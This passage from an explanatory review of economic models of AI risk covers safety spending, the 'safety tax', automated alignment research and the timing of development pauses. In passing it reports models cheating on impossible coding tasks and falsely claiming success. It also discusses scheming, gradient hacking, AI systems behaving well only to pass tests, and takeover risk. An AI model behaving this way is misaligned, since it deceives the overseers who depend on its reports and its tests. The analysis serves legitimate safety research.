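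Their estimates of willingness to pay change less. With γ at 1, a planner would permanently give up 87.5 percent of consumption to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. If a year of life is worth four years' consumption, the figure is about 75 percent. When consumption grows by 30 percent a year, giving up 87.5 percent of it sets people back by only seven years, so these sacrifices are smaller than they sound. To remove a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance 50 years later, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 25 percent.

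Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and cite an estimate of about $50 million for 2020. But it would be worth paying 87.5 percent of consumption only to remove the whole risk, and their model does not specify how much of the risk a given budget would remove.

### No planner sets the budget

Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, objected that Aschenbrenner's model assumes a global planner who decides how much the world spends on safety. Countries and companies actually decide separately, and each can leave safety spending to the others. The world's nuclear arsenals are evidence of this problem, since a planner acting for the whole world would be very unlikely to have built thousands of nuclear weapons.

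Aschenbrenner concedes that safety is a global public good, which the world is unlikely to fund optimally. He defends the planner's choice as a rough guide to what institutions will aim for over centuries, and as the most that even perfect institutions could get an impatient public to accept. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that acceleration usually raises total risk only if policy fails badly enough or if speed is itself dangerous.

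Their example allows a rough estimate of how much the objection matters. If governments counted only a quarter of the benefit of safety, they would start paying for it almost 50 years later than the planner, and the hazard would then be about three times as high as under the planner. The chance of long-run survival would fall from 65 percent to about 30, but it would stay above zero because tripling a finite cumulative hazard leaves it finite. So a constant degree of neglect makes survival much less likely but doesn't eliminate the Kuznets curve. Competition between AI developers could do more damage if it made the neglect worse as AI became more valuable.

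### Whether consumption causes the danger

According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's model the best argument that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils", but he doubts the link between danger and consumption. He thinks the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology instead. If so, a society could come to value consumption less without becoming any safer, since something like an engineered pathogen is dangerous even if nobody sells it.

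The rebuilt model is partly a reply to this criticism, and its hazard now rises with technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that this version withstands the criticism, and it does answer the narrow point. But they still assume that people can buy safety by giving up consumption, and that this protection can outpace the dangers of new technology (β > α). For AI, whether this holds depends on what protection people get for the consumption they give up. Declining to sell a dangerous AI model removes only some of the risk, because someone could still steal it from the developer.

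### The unmeasured exponent

Nobody has estimated the safety exponent (b in the first model, β in the second). Aschenbrenner found no good data on safety spending and describes his simulation as an illustration, not a calibration. He says the hazard also rises and then falls for many other values.

He also argues from history. Over the past century, the world economy and the danger from technology both seem to have grown many times over, while the share of output spent on safety appears to have risen from almost nothing. If danger grew even though safety's share was rising, a must be larger than b. This argument assumes that the danger really has grown, and it sets no upper limit on a. Aschenbrenner himself finds it "surprisingly possible" that a is too large for humanity to survive whatever it does.

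Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite cost-effectiveness estimates by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley as evidence of diminishing returns, which supports a β above 1 but not the claim that β is larger than α.

Whether catastrophe is avoidable depends heavily on the size of b. Hazem guesses that each doubling of research lowers AI risk by 5 percent. If that applied to the hazard rate and to all safety output, b would be about 0.07, a quarter of Aschenbrenner's illustrative value. Catastrophe would then be avoidable only if a were below about 0.11 on the low estimate of returns to research, or 0.22 on the high one. Aschenbrenner's illustrative value for a is 0.4, which is above both limits.

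## What if more capable AI needs more safety work?

Threshold models and models of unknown difficulty both treat the work needed to make AI safe as a fixed amount, D, so a field that keeps working gets closer to it every year. But methods that keep a chatbot safe may not be enough for an AI that designs its own successor. If the required amount rises with AI's capability, a field can do more work every year and still fall further behind.

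*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes Carlsmith's simple model of this. A developer's safety range is the highest level of capability it can develop or deploy safely, and its capability frontier is the highest level it has reached so far. The developer is safe only while the range is above the frontier. Safety research raises the range, and capability research raises the frontier. In terms of effort, the developer's total safety effort, E, must be at least S(C), the amount an AI of capability C requires.

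### Problems solved once and problems that keep growing

People who talk about "solving alignment" imagine eventually being able to stop investing in it, while people who talk about a "safety tax" imagine spending a share of their resources on safety forever. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) shows that both are special cases of S(C).

Some problems have a lasting solution. Engineers protect messages from noise with error-correcting codes, and buildings from fire with materials that still work in much larger buildings than anyone first had in mind. Once a solution like this exists, applying it takes little work and S(C) levels off. Computer security, by contrast, is an ongoing problem. Each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new ways in, so S(C) keeps climbing.

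Many problems can be partly solved once but still take continuing work or resources. Error-correcting codes make every message slightly less efficient, and security engineers often cleanly fix particular vulnerabilities, but new ones keep appearing.

Cotton-Barratt measures both capability and safety by the total resources people have put into them, such as dollars or researcher-months. The safety tax is the ratio of safety spending to capability spending. Suppose routine protection always costs 2 percent of capability spending, and developers must also spend $50 billion to solve one research problem before total capability spending reaches $100 billion.

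| Total capability spending | Required safety spending | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.2 billion | 2% |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | 2% |
| $100 billion | $52 billion | 52% |
| $1,000 billion | $70 billion | 7% |
| $10,000 billion | $250 billion | 2.5% |

### The shape of the peak

Because spending at different stages of a technology can differ by factors of a thousand, Cotton-Barratt plots S against C with both axes logarithmic. A constant tax of τ means S = τ × C, or

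log S = log C + log τ

so every constant tax is a 45-degree line, and a higher tax only moves the line up. If the required curve always stays below the 10 percent line, a developer that consistently spends a tenth as much on safety as on capability will be safe throughout. In the example, the curve follows the 2 percent line, jumps to just above the 50 percent line at $100 billion, then drifts back toward 2 percent. Cotton-Barratt also redraws the diagram with the tax itself on the vertical axis, which turns the 45-degree lines into horizontal ones and makes the peak easier to see.

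He guesses that whether developers can coordinate to pay depends mostly on the height of the peak. A peak of 0.1 percent of capability spending would be fairly easy to pay for, while a peak of 1,000 times capability spending would need very serious coordination.

A sudden peak is also harder to meet than a gradual one. In the example, as total capability spending rises from $50 billion to $100 billion, developers have to spend $51 billion on safety, although just before that 2 percent was enough. They could avoid the jump by doing the safety research early, but Cotton-Barratt notes that some of it may only be possible once AI reaches a certain capability.

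A short peak may be easier to fund because people can treat it as a one-off. The long-run level matters because competition eventually puts pressure on any cost developers have to keep paying. That level could be low even if the safest way of using AI is very expensive. A company that spends 100 times as much as usual on the most dangerous 0.1 percent of tasks raises its total costs by only about 10 percent.

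Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to peak partway through a technology's development. A weak technology needs little protection and a mature one only has to be run safely, but in between developers also have to do the safety research. There could be several peaks, or none above the long-run level if safety research finishes early. For AI, he thinks the tax is probably highest when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

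### Contours of risk

Safety is a matter of degree, so Cotton-Barratt replaces the single curve with contours, each showing the investment needed to keep risk at a given level as capability grows. Someone who expects the world to accept a 10 percent safety tax can follow the 10 percent line and see which contours it crosses.

The spacing of the contours depends on how precisely people know the required effort. Suppose that, for AI of a given capability, the required effort follows a log-uniform distribution between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years. Then 316 researcher-years leaves a 50 percent chance of falling short, and cutting that chance to 10 percent takes about 5,000, or 16 times as much. If the range spanned only a factor of two, the 10 percent contour would require just 32 percent more effort than the 50 percent contour.

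Cotton-Barratt thinks the contours for AI safety may be far apart. They would be closer together if people could tell, at least after investing, whether they had dealt with the problem.

### How fast safety has to grow

The simplest formula for a requirement that never levels off is

S = k × C^η

where k is a constant and η is the percentage rise in required effort for each 1 percent rise in capability. Taking logarithms and looking at how both sides change over time gives

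growth rate of S = η × growth rate of C

The doubling time of the required safety effort is therefore the doubling time of capability divided by η. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete on its own has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven months. If task length is the measure of capability and η is 0.5, safety effort has to double about every eight months.

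| η | Required effort doubles every | Required effort after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 months | 1.7 times today's |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 2.8 times today's |
| 1 | 4 months | 8 times today's |
| 1.5 | 2.7 months | 23 times today's |

The value of η depends on the measure of capability. If doubling total capability spending quadruples task length, then an η of 0.5 for task length is equivalent to an η of 1 for spending, which means a constant safety tax. The tax falls if η for spending is below 1 and rises if it is above 1.

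If a field adds the same amount of safety work each year, its total quickly falls short of what is needed. Suppose the field has accumulated 1,000 researcher-years, exactly enough for today's AI, and adds 100 a year. With η at 0.5, it needs 2,828 after one year but has 1,100. After two years it needs 8,000 but has 1,200. To keep up in the first year alone, it would have to add 1,828 researcher-years, about 18 times its usual amount.

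A much smaller η only postpones the problem. At 0.04, the requirement grows by less than 9 percent a year, and the field stays ahead for four years before falling behind in the fifth. It falls behind because a fixed budget adds the same amount every year, while the requirement grows exponentially.

### Why total effort can mislead

When the requirement moves, risk depends on how effort compares with it. Suppose AI without any safety work carries a 20 percent risk, and

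risk = 20% × S ÷ (S + E)

In this model, having exactly the required effort only halves the risk, so the requirement is not a strict threshold. With the fixed budget above, the risk rises from 10 percent to 14.4 percent after one year and 17.4 percent after two, even though total effort has grown by a fifth.

If the field had stopped working for those two years, the risk would have reached 17.8 percent. The extra 200 researcher-years therefore helped a little, but the growth in capability had a far larger effect. Someone who plotted risk against total effort would wrongly conclude that safety work was useless or harmful.

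If risk depends only on the ratio of E to S, one can also convert effort into time. With the requirement doubling every eight months, doubling total effort offsets eight months of progress in capability, and a 10 percent increase offsets about one month.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a difference instead of a ratio, subtracting people's ability to control AI from AI's capability. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. But the paper warns that this follows from the definition alone, and that it would take measurements to show that capability is actually outpacing control. A widening gap also doesn't prove that protection is inadequate. At the pace above, a field with four times the effort it needs could stop work for 16 months before falling short.

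This makes it hard to draw conclusions from *R²AI* (2025), which reports a widening gap between leading models' capability and safety scores. The paper endorses an "AI-45° Law", under which capability and safety should advance together along a diagonal. But scores on different tests have no common unit, so the diagonal depends on how the testers scale them. Even if the rule meant equal growth rates, it would require too much safety when η is 0.5 and too little when η is 1.5.

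### When AI does the research

Unlike solar panels, AI already does some of the research on both its own capabilities and its own safety, and it may eventually do most of both. The safety tax then depends on which kind of research AI speeds up first.

Suppose a developer needs a tenth as much effective safety research as capability research, where effective research means spending times the productivity gain from AI. If AI makes capability research ten times as productive and safety research only twice as productive, then

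safety spending ÷ capability spending = 10% × (10 ÷ 2) = 50%

If the two gains were swapped, 2 percent would be enough. For comparison, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of the takeoff period, a lab at full speed puts half its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety, so safety gets 10 percent as much compute as capability research.

The same reasoning applies over time. If the productivity of safety research grows in proportion to C^μ, the total safety work produced on a fixed budget eventually grows at μ times the growth rate of capability. A fixed budget can therefore keep pace if μ is at least η. With η at 0.5 and capability doubling every four months, AI would have to double the productivity of safety research every eight months.

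This condition doesn't depend on the speed of progress, but speed still affects how much safety work gets done at each level of capability. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if development goes twice as fast, each generation of AI has half as long to do safety research before a successor replaces it. With the same safety budget, the field would have done about half as much safety work by the time it reached any given level.

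There is good reason to expect capability research to speed up first. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that capability researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can't safely test for catastrophic behavior directly, so they have to judge how well results from substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, apply to the real case.

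This would also help explain a peak at mild to moderate superintelligence. Earlier systems have fewer ways to cause an existential catastrophe, and people still set the pace of both capability and safety research. Much stronger systems could probably automate research that has no simple score, and there would be a lot of earlier practice in aligning AI to draw on. Between these stages, AI might make capability research extremely fast while the need for human judgement still slows safety research.

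Automated safety research already works well where success is easy to score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic, two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while the agents closed 97 percent with about $18,000 of compute. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

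In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents on ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models and improved them over many rounds. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the winning method was the best of roughly 150.

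These results suggest that μ could be large for faults people already know how to measure. They provide little evidence about faults nobody can yet measure. Training against a single benchmark also didn't improve results on other tests.

Bowkis and colleagues worry about work that can't be scored reliably. Developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes, so a thousand studies that appear to support a model's safety could share one flaw and amount to much less effective effort than a thousand independent studies.

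### METR's estimate of the pace

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a combined benchmark index rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3. It also reports that METR thinks AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

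*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's caution that the speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks that are hard to define. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

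If the index tracks the logarithm of capability, doubling its rate of increase doubles the growth rate that safety effort needs, whatever η is. Suppose capability used to double every seven months and η is 0.5. Total safety effort then had to double every 14 months, growing 81 percent a year. If the index rises twice as fast, effort has to double every seven months, growing 228 percent a year. Across METR's plausible range, total effort has to reach between 2.2 and 5.9 times its current level within a year.

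The AI that speeds up AI research could also do some of the extra safety work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must speed up researchers to double the overall pace of AI progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labor. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

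If safety researchers got the same tenfold boost with no extra compute, their output would rise by the square root of ten, or 3.2 times. Their running total would eventually be about 3.2 times what it would otherwise have been. With the requirement doubling every seven months, this increase would offset just under a year of progress, after which they would need another boost.

It isn't clear how much of the boost goes to safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned METR check of how the company divides compute between capability and safety. One would need that split to estimate Anthropic's safety tax. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own snapshot of how it allocates compute and how much of its research is done by AI.

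In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the acceleration is hard for outside researchers to see without access to the companies' unreleased models. If public models are four months behind and capability doubles in that time, researchers who study only public models will underestimate the required safety effort by 29 percent when η is 0.5.

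During METR's visit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow capability progress so that safety measures could catch up. Halving the growth rate of capability would halve the growth rate needed for safety. How much this would reduce risk depends on the existing gap between the two, so models of the takeoff period need estimates of the starting danger as well as the pace of progress.

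### Why the requirement might keep rising

Bowkis and colleagues give two reasons to expect alignment to get harder as AI improves. More capable agents produce more complex work, such as elaborate experiments, which people find harder to check. They can also misbehave in more ways, so developers have to test for more things. For example, a more capable model might deliberately influence how training changes it (gradient hacking), which a weak model couldn't do.

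If the number of possible faults grew in proportion to capability and each took the same effort to rule out, η would be 1. If the effort per fault also grew in proportion to the square root of capability, η would be 1.5. Researchers can measure part of this by testing how well weak overseers supervise stronger models.

Current models already behave worse on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 percent of the time. These results don't show that a more capable model would cheat more on the same task. It might cheat less because it could do more tasks honestly, but people also give better models harder work.

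A change in how people use a model can also raise the requirement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that safeguards developed for one configuration may need revision when developers add tools, memory or permissions. Cotton-Barratt points out that earlier safety investment may become less relevant if a new kind of AI replaces the current one. The requirement would then jump even if capability hardly changed.

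### Why the requirement might level off

The evidence that methods carry over from one model to another is encouraging but covers only a small range of capability. Chen and colleagues took the best methods their agents had found on small models and applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted for all ten faults. The research part of the requirement barely rose over that range because no new research was necessary. But even if capability grew in proportion to a model's size, a factor of 4.7 would be only about nine months of progress at the current pace.

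A more ambitious hope is that each generation of AI will align the next. In the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, people first make sure that one agent isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). They then use many copies of it to study its successor, and hand more of the research to AI with each generation. If each successor is only slightly more capable, the current agent may be able to do the work needed to align it. S(C) could keep rising under this plan, but AI would supply the extra effort.

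There is some evidence for a single step. In another version of Chen and colleagues' study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 carried out alignment training on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent after Anthropic's full production training.

Every handover has to work, so small chances of failure add up. If each handover independently has a 99 percent chance of success, ten in a row will all succeed 90 percent of the time, but at 95 percent each, that falls to 60 percent. Developers could repair a failed step if they noticed it, but Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with failures that go unnoticed. After such a failure, a misaligned agent might help to judge whether its successor was safe.

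*Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate their output, including methods for detecting scheming. This would make each handover more reliable, provided the first agents could be trusted to do the work honestly. Anthropic says that aligned models might find solutions that people haven't reached, but also that today's rare misalignment might compound from one generation to the next. It adds that developers may be unable to build the tools to tell which is happening.

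## How much risk does extra time for safety research remove?

If stronger AI needs more safety work, slowing AI development gives researchers longer to do that work. But waiting has a cost, because existing AI and the world's other dangers can cause a catastrophe in the meantime. A month's delay lowers total risk only if

share of later hazard removed by a month's research × hazard still ahead > hazard of a month's waiting

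Suppose the remaining cumulative hazard is 0.7, which means about a 50 percent probability of catastrophe, and a month of waiting adds a hazard of 0.002. If a month of research removes 1 percent of the later hazard, it lowers that hazard by 0.007 and the delay is worthwhile. If it removes only 0.1 percent, the reduction is 0.0007 and the delay increases total risk.

### Weighing AI against other dangers

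*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses rough guesses to compare the risk removed by delaying superintelligence with the risk added. It assumes that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this chance by one percentage point. State risks such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change add about 0.003 percentage points a year. On these guesses, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

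Other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, weaken the case for delay. Their combined risk is about 8 percent over the century, or 0.08 percentage points a year if it is spread evenly. A year of delay still reduces AI risk by 12 times that much, but the benefit might not outweigh these other dangers if they are growing.

The guess of one percentage point a year assumes that a growing number of researchers and the increasing relevance of their work roughly offset diminishing returns. Risk then falls in a straight line from 50 percent to zero over 50 years. If research instead removed 2 percent of the remaining risk each year, the first year's gain would be the same, but the risk would still be 18 percent after 50 years.

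In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Damon Binder works out when to stop waiting. Society should launch a superintelligence once the chance of a safe launch, 1 − Q, grows by no more each year, in percentage terms, than the background risk of extinction, b. If the launch risk Q falls exponentially at a rate r, this happens when

r × Q ÷ (1 − Q) = b, or Q = b ÷ (b + r)

In Binder's example, the launch risk, Q, falls by 10 percent a year and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, so the best time to launch is when Q reaches about 1 percent. If Q starts at 50 percent, that would take nearly 40 years.

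Someone who cares mainly about their own survival would launch sooner. A government that faced a 1 percent annual risk of destruction would accept a launch risk of about 9 percent. Binder points out that publishing a new safety technique could therefore increase the danger if it made launching attractive to such a government while the risk was still too high for humanity as a whole.

### Counting ordinary deaths

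In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, or a death rate of 2.5 percent a year. Bostrom supposes that an aligned superintelligence would raise their life expectancy to 1,400 years by curing disease and aging. If the only options were to launch it now or never, launching would lengthen the average life at any risk of catastrophe below 97 percent.

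When waiting makes the launch safer, the best time to launch is when

launch risk = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the death rate before superintelligence and m₁ is the much lower rate after it. This is almost Binder's formula, with ordinary deaths in place of extinction. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, it gives a launch risk of 19 percent instead of 1 percent. The table shows Bostrom's best waiting times for four starting risks, with the launch risk from the formula in the last column.

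| Yearly fall in risk | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Launch risk after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting isn't worth the deaths that occur in the meantime.

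Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. Launching at high risk is optimal in the models largely because they leave out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction and little from a delay. Bostrom leaves their interests for later work and says the models don't by themselves support any policy. A pause could backfire, for example by shifting AI work to less careful developers.

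### Progress in phases

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of advances once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five years and 2 percent a year after that. The first 16 months of a pause would remove 48 percent of the original risk, and the next five years only another 12 percent of it.

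In this scenario, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends a pause of 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent. The assumed rate of progress drops at exactly these points, so the advice to pause briefly comes largely from the assumption of a short burst. Bostrom's suggestion that it may be best to reach AGI quickly and then pause also comes largely from this assumption, since research before AGI removes only 5 or 10 percent of the risk a year in these scenarios.

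Extra time can also let researchers test whether a system is safe. In another version of the model, the starting risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by a fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. A pass lowers the estimate to 24 percent, and a failure raises it to 64 percent. The model assumes that a dangerous AI wouldn't behave well just to pass.

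### The AI Futures Project's example

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes several ways for the US government to slow AI development:

- a temporary pause, with all of the companies' computing power serving customers
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research
- a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research
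- a cap on each company's existential risk, such as 1 percent a month, with outside assessors estimating the risk

The AI Futures Project calls the risk cap a safety-case regime and considers it the best option if done well. It supposes, "for the sake of example", that the takeoff period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. A safety-case regime could reduce that risk to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China, which would need about a year to catch up if US development halted.

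These figures are judgements. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses a model to work out how productive safety research would have to be for them to be correct.

### Gan's hazard equation

In Gan's model, capability F rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard rate is

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

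Here h(F) is the state risk and k(F) × dF/dt is the transition risk, which is zero during a pause because capability isn't rising. Safety knowledge, S, multiplies both risks by e^(−S), as in exponential reduction without a floor. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

The 75 percent risk at full speed corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, split equally between state and transition risk. Gan assumes that three quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability range. AI research speeds itself up, so a lab crosses that half in the last three months. The monthly hazard rate starts at 0.0047 and reaches 1.20 by the end.

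To find the value of safety research, Gan treats the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the very start, with safety research continuing at its usual share of computing power. The pause has to bring the cumulative hazard down to 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent risk. If σ is the amount of knowledge gained per month,

0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12σ)) ÷ σ + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511

The total hazard is the hazard during the pause plus the hazard afterwards. The hazard during the pause starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as researchers learn. Solving for σ, the monthly rate at which research lowers the hazard, gives 0.0861, so each month of research removes 8.3 percent of the remaining later hazard. A year of research leaves 35.6 percent of the later hazard, or 0.493, and the pause itself adds 0.018.

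The first month of the pause is worth about

0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117

in cumulative hazard. The cost of waiting is only 2 percent of the benefit, because the AI at the start of the takeoff period isn't yet very dangerous.

Bostrom's burst of risk reduction, at 70 percent a year, amounts to 9.5 percent a month. This is close to Gan's rate, but the burst lasts less than four months. The table applies both rates to a starting risk of 75 percent.

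| Length of pause | Risk with Gan's learning rate | Risk with Bostrom's phases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 6 months | 57% | 49% |
| 1 year | 40% | 43% |
| 2 years | 18% | 38% |
| 3 years | 8% | 36% |

A one-year pause would remove nearly the same amount of risk under both sets of assumptions. A second year would remove much further risk under only one of them, because its benefit depends on how soon researchers run out of easy improvements.

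### Early months or late months

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the takeoff period, when moving too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI can help with alignment. In Gan's baseline, pausing early is worth more. The value of a month's pause falls from 0.117 at the start to zero at month 15.9 and is negative after that. By then the current AI is dangerous to keep using, and there is less future hazard for new knowledge to reduce.

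Gan then considers what happens if stronger AI makes safety research more productive, or if old knowledge becomes less useful for stronger AI. In these calculations, the lab pauses for 12 months and moves its capability research compute into safety, so it learns 2.16 times as fast as usual.

| Productivity by the end of takeoff | Knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk after the best pause |
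|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 27% |

A substantially later pause is best only when both changes happen together, and even then it improves on an immediate pause by just 3 percentage points. But if AI comes to do most safety research, productivity could rise more than threefold, which would strengthen the AI Futures Project's case.

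If safety research achieves nothing, most ways of slowing down raise the risk. Limiting the share of compute for capability research enough to lengthen the takeoff period by a year adds 5.4 percentage points. Allowing only older models to do AI research adds 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes late, when state risk is highest.

A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later passes through the most dangerous levels faster and accumulates less state risk. But if catching up rapidly adds transition risk, the pause could raise the total risk.

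### What a regulator could guarantee

A regulator might want to promise both that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that no AI capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't take the lead. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 0.016 for each of three companies.

Whether a lab can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is. Without any safety knowledge, the final AI would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Research therefore has to add ln 57, or about 4.05, to S. A lab that put all its compute into safety would learn 2.74 times as fast as usual and add 0.236 a month at the fitted productivity, so it would need 17.2 months. The takeoff period can last at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If productivity is below 17.2 ÷ 30, or 57 percent, of the fitted value,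 no policy can keep both promises. At that threshold, each month of research at the usual level of safety effort removes about 4.8 percent of later hazard.

This is a minimum, because a lab that spends everything on safety never develops the final AI. Gan also finds a simple policy that works at 0.69 of the fitted productivity:

1. For 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and leaves capability where it is.
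2. It then repeats the full-speed path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the other seven eighths go to safety.

This policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe if productivity is 0.69 of the fitted value, and a 2 percent risk if it equals the fitted value. Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value.

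Under this policy, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. Gan's model leaves out how a lab without customers would pay for its chips. If the regulator could be sure that productivity is at least the fitted value, the lab could instead pause for 7.5 months and then keep serving customers. The risk would again be 8 percent, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

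The ceiling alone doesn't keep the total risk low, because a hazard just below it for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent risk of catastrophe. The simulated risks are much lower because the hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time. Without a deadline, the hazard is easier to keep below the ceiling, but development could take far longer. One rule slows capability research just enough to keep the hazard below the ceiling, and the resulting delay is 25 months at half the fitted productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

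The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same whether the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to that risk. They fall to 0.50 and 0.59 if the full-speed takeoff period is 36 months instead of 18.

### More compute instead of more time

A lab can also do more safety research without delaying new capabilities if it takes the compute from customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan considers a lab that uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. If the lab moves some of the customers' share to safety, customers lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the takeoff period.

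If the lab does most of the extra safety work early, a 75 percent risk falls to 51 percent and a 25 percent risk falls to 14 percent. The cumulative hazard falls by a little under half in both cases.

Compute has strongly diminishing returns in this model. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab also learns from watching its AI in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

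learning rate ÷ usual rate = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

In Gan's model, tripling the safety share speeds up learning by only 37 percent, whereas doubling the time available doubles the learning. Gan assumed these returns rather than measuring them, so the model can't show whether safety research is short of time or short of compute.

Taking the compute from capability research instead of from customers would also slow development and give researchers more time. At the fitted productivity, each unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than a unit taken from customers. If productivity is below about 16 percent of the fitted value, it removes less hazard than a unit taken from customers, because the longer exposure to dangerous AI outweighs the extra learning.

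### How much rests on judgement

The rate of 8.3 percent a month comes from one illustrative pair of risk judgements. If the AI Futures Project had estimated that a safety-case regime would leave a 60 percent risk instead of 40, the rate would be 3.6 percent a month, and no policy could meet both Gan's ceiling and deadline. An estimate of 20 percent would give a rate of 14.5 percent a month. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these three risk estimates.

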